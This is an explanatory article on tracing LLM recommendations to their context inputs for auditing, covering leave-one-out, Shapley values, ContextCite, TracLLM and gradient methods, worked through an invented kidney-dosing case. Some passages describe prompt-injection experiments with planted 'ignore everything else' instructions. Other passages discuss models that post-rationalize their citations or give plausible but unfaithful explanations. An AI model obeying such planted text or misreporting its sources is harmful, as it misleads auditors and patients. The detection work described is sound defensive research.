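# Tracing an AI Model's Recommendations Back to Its Inputs for Auditing

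## What does it mean to trace a recommendation to its inputs?

Tracing an AI model's recommendation to its inputs means finding out which of the documents, records and messages given to the model each part of the recommendation is based on. Researchers usually call this attribution. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, which people now use to read case files, patient records and policy documents and to suggest what to do next. When a recommendation turns out to be wrong, or when someone has to sign off on it, an auditor will want to know where it came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was held liable for its chatbot's false answer about a refund on bereavement fares. The paper argues that the airline could have checked the answer against its official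 policy if it had known where the answer came from.

Saying that a model's statement "rests on" a document can mean that the document supports the statement or that it led the model to make the statement. Either can be true without the other.

### From context to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is everything it can read at a given moment, including the instructions, the user's question, any attached files, and the part of its answer it has already written. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", with the rest spread over other words. The software picks one token, adds it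 to the end of the context, and runs the model again. It produces a full page of advice by repeating these steps, so later sentences depend on earlier ones as well as on the files.

Most systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Always taking the most probable token would give the same answer to the same context every time, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Because of the random draw, two runs on the same files can end in different advice. This is one reason for an auditor to study how probable a statement was, and not only that the model once produced it.

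The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context plus the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(claim | context) = log P(t₁ | context) + log P(t₂ | context, t₁) + …

The result is the claim's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the model is to write the claim. Suppose a claim has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.68, which has a natural logarithm of −0.38. If a change to the files cuts the second probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the log-probability falls by 2.08 to −2.46, and the model is one-eighth as likely to write the claim. Long statements score lower than short ones merely because they contain more tokens, so it is more useful to compare the same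 statement under two different contexts. The method also works for a sentence in the middle of an answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) computes the probability of the chosen sentence while keeping everything the model wrote before it.

### What the model knew before it read anything

An answer draws on what the model learned in training as well as on its context. During training, a model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, and it stores the facts it picks up in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric or in-weight knowledge. Reading a file after training does not change the weights.

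Brink and colleagues had to separate the two sources for their experiments, and their procedure gives some idea of the overlap. They asked three fairly small open models, in several ways, for names that appeared in Wikipedia passages the models were not shown. The models could supply roughly half of the names from memory. Larger models could presumably supply more. An auditor should therefore expect that a good part of a published guideline or a standard reference work is already in a model's weights, whereas a patient's lab result from this morning is not.

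A model can draw its answer from the file in its context or from what it learned in training. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. If the two sources agree, the answer reads the same whichever one the model used, so nobody can identify the source from the wording alone.

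### A worked example

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the running example. A clinical assistant built on a language model reads five files about a patient:

- A: a lab report giving a kidney function value of 28 (lower values mean weaker kidneys)
- B: a discharge letter that repeats the value of 28
- C: an excerpt from a guideline advising a lower dose of a certain drug when the value is below 30
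- D: a medication list showing that the patient takes this drug at the standard dose
- E: a notice from the patient's insurer, with nothing in it about kidneys or the right dose

The assistant recommends lowering a patient's dose. It writes that the patient's kidney function is 28, that the guideline advises a lower dose when kidney function is below 30, and that the patient takes the standard dose.

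An auditor cannot check this as one block, because no single file covers it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, suggest breaking text down into statements that make sense on their own and that do not divide further into separate statements. Their example is a sentence saying that in 2010 Barack Obama was president of the United States and a father of two, which contains two such statements. A source for one need not be a source for the other. The assistant's advice contains four:

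| Claim | Files that support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The patient's kidney function is 28 | A, and independently B |
| 2. The guideline advises a lower dose below 30 | C |
| 3. The patient takes the standard dose | D |
| 4. The dose should be lower | A or B, together with C and D |

Claim 4, the recommendation itself, appears in none of the files, so a reader has to infer it. That inference can be challenged in a way that the number 28 can't. For instance, the full guideline might list exceptions that the excerpt leaves out.

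### Support and influence

The table records only support. An artifact (any identifiable item in the context, such as one of these files) supports a claim if a reader could infer the claim from it. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution and describe three tests for it. The strictest requires the same words to appear in the source. A looser one allows a paraphrase, and the loosest allows anything that follows logically from the source, though logic applied to ordinary language is always somewhat approximate. Claim 1 would pass a strict test, while claim 4 can pass only the loosest.

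Support does not depend on who or what wrote the claims. The same files would support the same four claims if a different model, or a nurse, had written them, so an auditor can check support with only the files and the answer.

Influence is a fact about a particular model on a particular occasion. An artifact influences a claim if changing or removing the artifact changes how likely the model is to make the claim. This is what Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution. Their main definition concerns training data, and asks how a model would have behaved had its developers trained it without a given document. In an appendix they point out that one can ask the same about the context: what would the output have been if the source had not been there? Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their work on that second question. In symbols, the influence of file C on a claim is

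log P(claim | A, B, C, D, E) − log P(claim | A, B, D, E)

and the usual way to estimate it is ablation, which means taking material out and measuring the change. A number that estimates influence in this way is an attribution score.

A model can make the same claim in different words, which complicates tracing. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the claim would be the same, but if the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers", the model would no longer be making the original claim. A score based only on the probability of the original wording may change in both cases. In the clinical case, an auditor has to make sure that the measurement does not count a shift from "lower the dose" to "reduce the dose" as influence on claim 4.

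An artifact can support a claim without influencing it. If the model learned the dosing rule in training, it may still write that the guideline advises a lower dose below 30, with almost the same probability, when C is removed. C then has hardly any measured influence on claim 2, even though it fully supports it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the same situation with software documentation, where a passage correctly states that a function works in a certain version of a programming library but can get a score near zero because the model already knows this. Duplicates have a similar effect, because the value of 28 is still in B if the auditor removes A.

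A source can also influence a claim without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in its context and states something false. A search for support finds nothing, since no source says what the model said, but a search for influence leads to the misread passage. If the assistant had written that the guideline advises a lower dose below 60, C would very likely be the reason for the claim but would not support it. Similarly, if removing the insurer's notice, E, made "lower the dose" much less probable, E would have influenced claim 4 without supporting it, because nothing in E bears on whether the patient needs a lower dose. Most hospitals would want to know about that influence.

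Influence matters even when the files support the recommendation, because a hospital uses an assistant many times and guidelines change. If the files justify the lower dose, the patient gets the right treatment whether or not the model relied on them, and for a single decision that may be enough. But a model that answers from memory will look fine until a revised guideline with a different threshold appears in its context, and it may then keep recommending the old one. Checking support can catch that error once the model has made it, while measuring influence gives some chance of noticing beforehand that the model is answering from memory.

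### Faithfulness and plausibility

Support and influence concern the link between an artifact and a claim. Auditors also receive explanations from the model or from a tool that analyzes it, which need their own standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

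Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust it when he shouldn't. In the clinical example, "I lowered the dose because kidney function is 28 and the guideline sets a limit of 30" is very plausible. But if the insurer's notice was in fact the deciding factor, that explanation would be unfaithful. A faithful one would name the notice, which would alarm anyone reviewing the recommendation.

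Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human reviewers should not grade faithfulness, because a reviewer who finds an explanation sensible has measured its plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, since sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

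They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses nearly the same definition, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

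### What an auditor may have to work with

Four kinds of evidence commonly bear on a recommendation, and each answers a different question:

- A log of what the system supplied: which artifacts were in the context when the model answered?
- The model's citations: which artifacts did the model name as sources for each claim?
- Measured attribution scores: how much does the probability of a claim depend on each artifact?
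- A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer: what steps did the model write down on the way to the recommendation?

The log establishes the least of these but is the hardest to do without, since an artifact that never reached the context cannot have influenced the answer through it. But the log doesn't show whether the model used an artifact that was there. Citations and reasoning traces are written by the model under audit, and either can be unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Their example is a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a document that happens to agree. In such cases, which they call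 post-rationalization, the answer and the citation look exactly as they would if the model had used the document.

When a model is asked where its answer came from, its reply is one more piece of text to evaluate. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the two questions, they altered the stored results of the model's earlier computation. When a model had answered from memory, inserting a document that stated the answer never changed its report. But when they copied in the stored results for the question and answer from a run with a supporting document, the report changed in every eligible case, even though the wording of the answer and the document actually present stayed the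 same. So the reports do depend on something left over from producing the answer. The experiments don't show whether this is a record of which source the model used or only of whether a suitable document was available, a difference that matters considerably for an audit.

For claim 2, an auditor could easily find that the log shows file C in the context, the model's answer cites C, the reasoning trace quotes the threshold of 30, and C's attribution score is close to zero. These findings are consistent, because C was in the context and supports the claim, but the model may have already known the rule. The score alone cannot show whether the model used the file.

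## How can removing an input show whether a claim depended on it?

The simplest attribution score applies the formula for file C's influence to each artifact in turn, with the wording of the claim fixed. Researchers call it leave-one-out:

LOO(artifact) = log P(claim | full context) − log P(claim | full context without the artifact)

A score of zero means that removing the artifact did not change the claim's likelihood, and a score of 2.3 means that the removal made the claim one-tenth as likely. The score is negative when the model is more likely to make the claim without the artifact, for instance because the artifact contradicts the claim.

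The model computes how probable the existing text is instead of writing a new answer, so random token sampling doesn't affect the result. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) counts one run of the model for the full context and one more for each source.

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing a whole file is less likely to cause this problem, but it still can, for example if a letter mentions "the attached report" and the report has been removed.

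### When two files contain the same fact

In the clinical example, the lab report (A) and the discharge letter (B) both support claim 1, that the patient's kidney function is 28. Suppose an auditor leaves the other three files in place and gets these results:

| Files present, besides C, D and E | Log-probability of claim 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.10 | 90% |
| A only | −0.12 | 89% |
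| B only | −0.12 | 89% |
| Neither | −4.00 | 2% |

The leave-one-out score of A is −0.10 − (−0.12) = 0.02, and B's score is the same. The model hardly ever gives the number 28 when both files are removed, but someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that neither file mattered.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this could hide an attack. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context gives the date, and another is a planted instruction to ignore everything else and output that same date. If either passage is removed, the model can still get the date from the other, so both get low scores.

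Shapley values address this by testing more combinations of files. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a claim, the method adds the files to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each file raises the claim's log-probability when added. A file's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders.

Two files can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the log-probability from −4.00 to −0.12, a gain of 3.88, and B then adds 0.02. If B comes first, B adds 3.88 and A adds 0.02. Each file's Shapley value is the average of its two gains, (3.88 + 0.02) / 2 = 1.95. The two values sum to 3.90, the whole difference between having both files and having neither. Shapley values always sum to this difference, whereas the two leave-one-out scores sum to 0.04.

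For n artifacts the formula is

Shapley(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of the other artifacts, |S| is the number of artifacts in the set, and v(S) is the claim's log-probability when only S is in the context. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the artifacts in S come before i. Leave-one-out uses only the term where S contains every artifact except i.

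Leave-one-out can also overstate the files' total effect when a claim depends on having them together. Suppose claim 4, the advice to lower the dose, has a log-probability of −0.20 with both the guideline (C) and the medication list (D), −3.00 with only one of them, and −3.20 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each file 2.80, or 5.60 in total, although the two files together raise the log-probability by only 3.00. Their Shapley values are 1.50 each.

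Leave-one-out can miss an input's contribution even when no input is a copy of another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the same ideas to teams of AI agents, reports a case where three agents had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0. Leave-one-out scored them 0, 8 and 0, giving the first agent no credit.

### Which score suits which audit

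Leave-one-out is the right score if the hospital wants to know whether the assistant would still have given the number 28 without the lab report. The assistant would have, because of the letter. To find out which files the claim came from, the hospital needs something like the Shapley values. An administrator who confuses the two questions and trims the files using leave-one-out scores could justify dropping A because its score is 0.02, and could use the same table to justify dropping B. Dropping both would remove the number altogether.

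Giving copies full credit faces a serious objection. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the situation to asking several people the way to a café. If the second person only repeats the first, an explanation that credits both suggests that independent sources agreed. In the clinical case, whoever wrote the discharge letter probably copied the number from the lab report, so a reader could easily take two scores of 1.95 to mean two measurements.

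Their alternative credits each part of the context only for information about the output that the rest of the context does not provide. In the café story, they want the first speaker to keep the credit and the second to get almost none. But by their own mathematics, two exact duplicates both score zero, because each is recoverable from the other. The method thus avoids a false impression of agreement, although, like leave-one-out, it misses the influence of duplicated information. *Semantic Cooperative Games* instead argues that a reasonable division should give copies equal, nonzero credit.

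For an audit, it seems better to report the effects of removing files separately and together than to give each file a single number. The auditor can state that removing either A or B alone lowers the claim's score by 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 3.90. No removal experiment can show whether the letter is independent evidence. For that, someone has to find out where the letter's author got the number.

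A Shapley value also may not measure influence. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer. It breaks the answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and computes the values from those ratings. Because the ratings measure support, the scores would be the same if the model had written the same answer from memory. An auditor who receives "Shapley scores" from a vendor should therefore ask what quantity the vendor averaged.

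Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for every combination of artifacts. Five files have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but 20 files have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact computation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. The usual alternative is to average over a random sample of orders.

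### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the task under its present name, context attribution, in 2024. Their method, ContextCite, removes many sources at once, at random, and works out from the results which ones mattered:

1. Split the context into sources. The paper mostly uses sentences.
2. Give each source an even chance of staying or going, and have the model compute the probability of the original statement with only the remaining sources. Repeat this with fresh random choices, at least 32 times in the paper's main tests.
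3. Convert each probability p into log(p / (1 − p)), known as its logit. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits can take any value, which suits the straight-line model of the next step.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from a constant plus one weight for each source that is present. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero.
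5. Use the weights as attribution scores.

Thirty-two runs can be enough because most of the weights are close to zero. An ordinary linear fit needs at least as many observations as it has weights to find, so it would need at least 98 runs for the paper's 98-sentence example about the weather in Antarctica. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and usually found only a handful, even in long contexts. If k out of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log d, so a much longer file requires few extra runs as long as the statement still depends on a few sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had nearly all the influence on the statement, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

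The main tests used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a Wikipedia article, Hotpot QA has questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarize. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat four alternatives: leave-one-out, similarity in meaning between each source and the statement, the model's attention weights, and its gradients. Using up to 256 runs could improve the scores further. A smaller test on a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

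ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values from random removals, especially with few runs. ContextCite did less well when the sources were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a statement depends on too many words at once, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

At 32 runs, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer. But the runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. For the clinical assistant, a single batch would cover all four claims.

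The paper also tests ContextCite on prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. Such an instruction can influence the output without supporting what it says. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 90 times. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The researchers had thought the planted text caused the refusal, but the model refused even without it, and the removals had identified the right cause.

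Linear models can handle repeated information poorly, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we fit a plain linear model to the four log-probabilities in the kidney example's table above, without the logit or the LASSO penalty. The average with A present is −0.11 and the average with A absent is −2.06, so A gets a weight of 1.95, and so does B. These weights happen to equal the Shapley values, though the two methods generally differ with more than two files. They divide credit fairly but predict the effect of removing A alone badly: the model predicts that the log-probability will fall by 1.95, when it actually falls by 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few of the random removals and checking whether the fitted model predicts them.

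### Two measures of how good the scores are

For that check, the ContextCite paper uses two metrics that later work has adopted. One is the top-k log-probability drop, which is how far the statement's log-probability falls when the auditor removes the k highest-scoring sources. A larger drop means the method was better at picking out influential sources. The paper uses k = 1, 3 and 5. For k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition finds the single removal that lowers the log-probability most. A larger k helps when sources duplicate each other. For claim 1, where A and B are duplicates, the drop is 0.02 when k = 1 and 3.90 when k = 2, provided that the method ranks A and B highest.

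The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the attribution scores together. Park and colleagues devised it for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. The auditor makes a number of random removals and, for each one, adds up the attribution scores of the remaining sources to get a prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the statement's actual probabilities. It is 1 if the removals fall in the same order on both measures and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

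LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so a high LDS does not mean that the sizes of the scores are right. For files A and B alone, scores of 0.02 each and scores of 1.95 each both give a perfect LDS, because both predict that the claim is most likely with two files and least likely with none. Wrong sizes can lead to a wrong order once other files are included. If the insurer's notice (E) had a leave-one-out score of 0.03, above A's 0.02, leave-one-out would predict that the claim is more likely with E alone than with A alone, which is badly wrong.

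Both measures rely on removing inputs, and Trinh and colleagues argue that these measures can therefore miss errors that come from what the model learned in training.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

The compute needed for leave-one-out depends on the number of runs, the amount of text in each and the size of the model. A patient file of 300 sentences needs 301 runs, each over nearly the whole file. *AttriBoT* uses a set of shortcuts to reduce all three. Liu and colleagues tested them on two large open models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion).

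A model caches intermediate results for each token as it reads, and these depend only on the text up to that point. If the auditor removes the 200th sentence, the cached results for the first 199 are still valid. Reusing cached results saves about half of the computation in theory and made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

A second shortcut is to work from large pieces to small ones. The auditor first scores whole paragraphs by removing them, then tests single sentences only within the few that score highest, perhaps two out of ten. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On Hotpot QA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

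Using a smaller model of the same family to score the sources reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how probable that answer is with and without each source. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. In a more careful variant, the small model only shortlists sources, and the large model then scores them. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sources included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

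Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so tracing an answer took about one-thirtieth as long as writing it. Liu and colleagues tested them on three sets of questions about supplied documents (SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, the last about research papers). They mainly compared the results with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores. This comparison shows how well the shortcuts approximate leave-one-out, but they have the same problem with duplicates.

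Two of the shortcuts need extra care in an audit. Testing large pieces before small ones can help with duplicates if both copies are in the same paragraph, because they are removed together. If the copies are in different files, like A and B, removing either file alone has little effect, so both are ruled out in the first round. The other shortcut uses a small model's scores, which may not apply to the large model. The small model has probably memorized less, so it may depend on the guideline excerpt (C) for a rule that the large model has memorized. Even if the two models' scores correlate highly over thousands of sentences, they may differ on the sentence being audited.

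### Searching a long context

*TracLLM* is a method for finding a few influential passages among hundreds. The auditor chooses the number of passages to look for, K. The method splits the context into somewhat more than K groups and computes a Shapley value for each group as a whole. It keeps the K groups with the highest values, cuts each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, this takes six rounds and roughly 60 model runs for each random order used in the Shapley estimate, compared with 200 runs when computing a value for each passage separately.

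Wang and colleagues add two adjustments. They average only the largest gains, for example the top 20%, because a passage may do nothing until its partner is present. They also combine several scoring methods by taking each passage's highest score. Both changes make influential passages easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. In the kidney example, the top 20% of gains would all be 3.88, so A and B together would score 7.76, about twice the total effect. *TracLLM* is therefore better suited to finding passages that may have influenced the output than to dividing responsibility among them.

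In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer at five random places in a long document, cut the document into 100-word passages, and tried to identify the passages containing planted text. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with documents of about 11,000 words. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained planted text.

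| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone as the context | 0.94 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite with 500 random removals | 0.72 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out does so badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. More surprisingly, the method in the first row, which gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the wrong answer becomes, worked as well as *TracLLM* in about one-hundredth of the time. It works here because any one copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that it fails when a claim needs two passages together. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone makes the model likely to say that Alice is taller than Charlie.

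They also prove that, if K is large enough, the basic search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage when any one of them is sufficient or when all of them are necessary. The clinical recommendation fits neither case. If it depends on the files in the same way that they support it, it needs C, D, and at least one of A and B. The search may still find all four files, but the proof does not guarantee it.

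All these methods use the probability the model assigns to a fixed text, which some commercial models do not provide. For those models, Wang and colleagues remove part of the context, have the model answer again, and measure how much the wording of the new answer overlaps with the original. This brings back the problem of paraphrase, because "prescribe less of the drug" and "lower the dose" give the same advice but share only the word "the".

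### A cost that does not grow with the context

None of these shortcuts guarantees a limit on the error in its leave-one-out estimates. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the leave-one-out results for all sources at once and has such a guarantee, under an assumption about the model.

They start by making removal gradual. Each source i gets a weight wᵢ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed), and raising the weight reduces how much the rest of the model's computation can draw on that source. The other tokens keep their original positions, unlike when someone deletes text. The log-probability of the fixed answer is then a function of all the weights, and near the full context it has a Taylor series:

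f(w) = f(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Each a term is the effect of slightly reducing one source on its own. The b terms cover pairs of sources and the curvature of each source's own effect, and further terms cover larger combinations. Backpropagation, which developers use in training, gives f(0) and all the a terms exactly in a single pass. The remaining terms are the obstacle, because 1,000 sources have a million b coefficients and a billion of the next kind.

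The algorithm therefore never lists the higher terms. It shifts all the weights at once in a random direction and computes how the slopes change along that direction. Each measurement is a sketch, a compressed and noisy summary of the higher terms. The algorithm combines several sketches to estimate the part of those terms that matters for each source, dropping the most extreme values and averaging the rest. It then removes the sources with the least certain estimates one by one to get their exact results.

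The assumption is called stability. It requires the higher terms to shrink quickly: for every positive number B, the combined size of the coefficients of degree r must be at most α(B) / Bʳ. With B = 4, that limits the second-degree coefficients to α(4)/16 and the third-degree ones to α(4)/64. If this holds, the algorithm needs on the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε

model calls to bring every estimate within ε × α(4) of the true value, with 99% probability. Halving the error a little more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any method that learns about the function only through calls of this kind needs at least that many, up to a constant factor, in the worst case. The lower bound does not rule out a faster method that exploits the model's internal structure in some other way.

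The number of calls needed does not depend on the number of sources. If a certain accuracy takes 1,000 calls with 10,000 sources, it also takes about 1,000 with a million sources, where direct leave-one-out would need a million runs. With only 100 sources, the auditor would do the 100 removals instead. If an earlier technique for training data were adapted to this task, the number of calls would grow with the logarithm of the number of sources and with 1/ε².

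Each call still has to process the whole context, so longer contexts take more time, and each call needs more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. Memory use also grows with the number of sources. More importantly, the number of calls stays constant only if α(4) does not rise as the context gets longer. Strong interactions between sources make the higher terms larger and the guarantee weaker. Duplicates like A and B interact strongly because removing one has almost no effect unless the other is also removed.

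There is little evidence so far that real models are stable. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a prompt with 12 short news items, only one of which contained the answer to the question. They handled that item exactly and used sketches for the other 11. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four degrees, as stability would require, and the sketches were less noisy than the earlier technique's. They call these experiments "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and note that with 12 items direct removal may well be faster. The prompt also contained no second copy of the answer, so the test provides little evidence about files that repeat each other. Because the algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, even a perfect run on the clinical files would give A and B only 0.02 each.

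## What can the model's internal computation add?

Someone who has a model's weights can examine the computation that turns the files into the answer, as well as run removal experiments. This can reduce the number of runs from dozens or hundreds to two or three, and it sometimes reveals the intermediate steps between a file and a claim. But a large value inside the model doesn't by itself mean that a file affected the answer, so researchers still use removal to check most of these methods.

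### Gradients

A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Unlike the token itself, these numbers can change by tiny amounts. The gradient gives the rate at which a claim's log-probability would change with each number, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every token at once.

An auditor can score a token by taking the slope of the model's output along each coordinate of the token's embedding, multiplying it by the difference between that coordinate and a neutral token's, and adding up the products. This method, called input-times-gradient, estimates how replacing the token with the neutral one would change the output, assuming the slopes stay constant between the two embeddings.

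The slope often changes. Suppose that the lab report (A) is the only file with the kidney value, and imagine a dial that runs from 0 (report absent) to 1 (report fully present). As the dial goes from 0 to 0.5, the log-probability of claim 1 rises steadily from −4.00 to −0.10. It then stays level, because the model already gives the number 28 a very high probability. The slope at 1 is therefore zero, and so is the report's gradient score, even though deleting the report would lower the log-probability by 3.90. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that gradients may miss the parts of a model that matter.

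### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017, which is to average the slope over the whole range of the dial. If x stands for the original embeddings, x′ for the neutral ones and F for the claim's log-probability, the score of the i-th number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Here t is the position of the dial, which moves all the embeddings together from neutral to original. In practice, software averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. In the example, the slope is 7.80 over the first half of the range and zero over the second, so the average is 3.90, which is the correct answer.

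Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores add up to the difference in F between the original context and the neutral one. Each small step between the two contexts changes F by the sum of every number's change times its slope, and the integral adds up these changes.

Now add the discharge letter (B) back, and suppose for simplicity that one copy of the value has the same effect as two. As both files fade in together, the log-probability reaches its maximum at the halfway point. Each file has a slope of 3.90 before that point and zero after it, so each gets 1.95. These match the Shapley values, whereas plain gradients give both files zero.

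Like Shapley values, these scores do not show the effect of removing A or B alone. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would respond to changes in an input. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The model may also behave oddly on an embedding halfway between "28" and a neutral token, because that embedding does not correspond to any word and so never appeared in training.

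Arora and colleagues instead train scores directly to pick out the parts of a model that matter. On a benchmark for this task, their method beat input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and several others. The benchmark tests whether methods find the right internal components on short, artificial problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about tracing a recommendation to a file.

### Relevance propagation

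Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, also works backward from the output, but it uses hand-designed rules instead of ordinary slopes. The output score is the starting relevance. At each step, the method divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 1 computed 3 + 2 = 5, its two inputs get 0.6 and 0.4. The division continues until all the relevance has reached the input tokens.

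Sums are easy to divide in this way, but a simple proportional rule doesn't work when language models multiply computed quantities together or rescale them. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for these operations and needs about one forward and one backward pass.

Researchers still use relevance propagation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include it in a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For an audit, the main drawback of AttnLRP is that it divides up the output score but doesn't measure what would have happened without the files, which is what an auditor asking about influence wants to know.

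### Attention weights

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token's position to another. At each position, an attention head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head takes the weighted average of the information at those positions and passes it on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, each with its own weights.

Researchers have disagreed about how well attention weights explain a model's output, although the weights seem to show which parts of the input it used. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested the idea on older, recurrent networks. They found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights drastically without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends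 on the definition of explanation, and that altering the weights for one example at a time, apart from the rest of the model, proves little. When they built the alternative weights into a simple diagnostic model, these did worse than the original weights, which suggested that the originals held real information.

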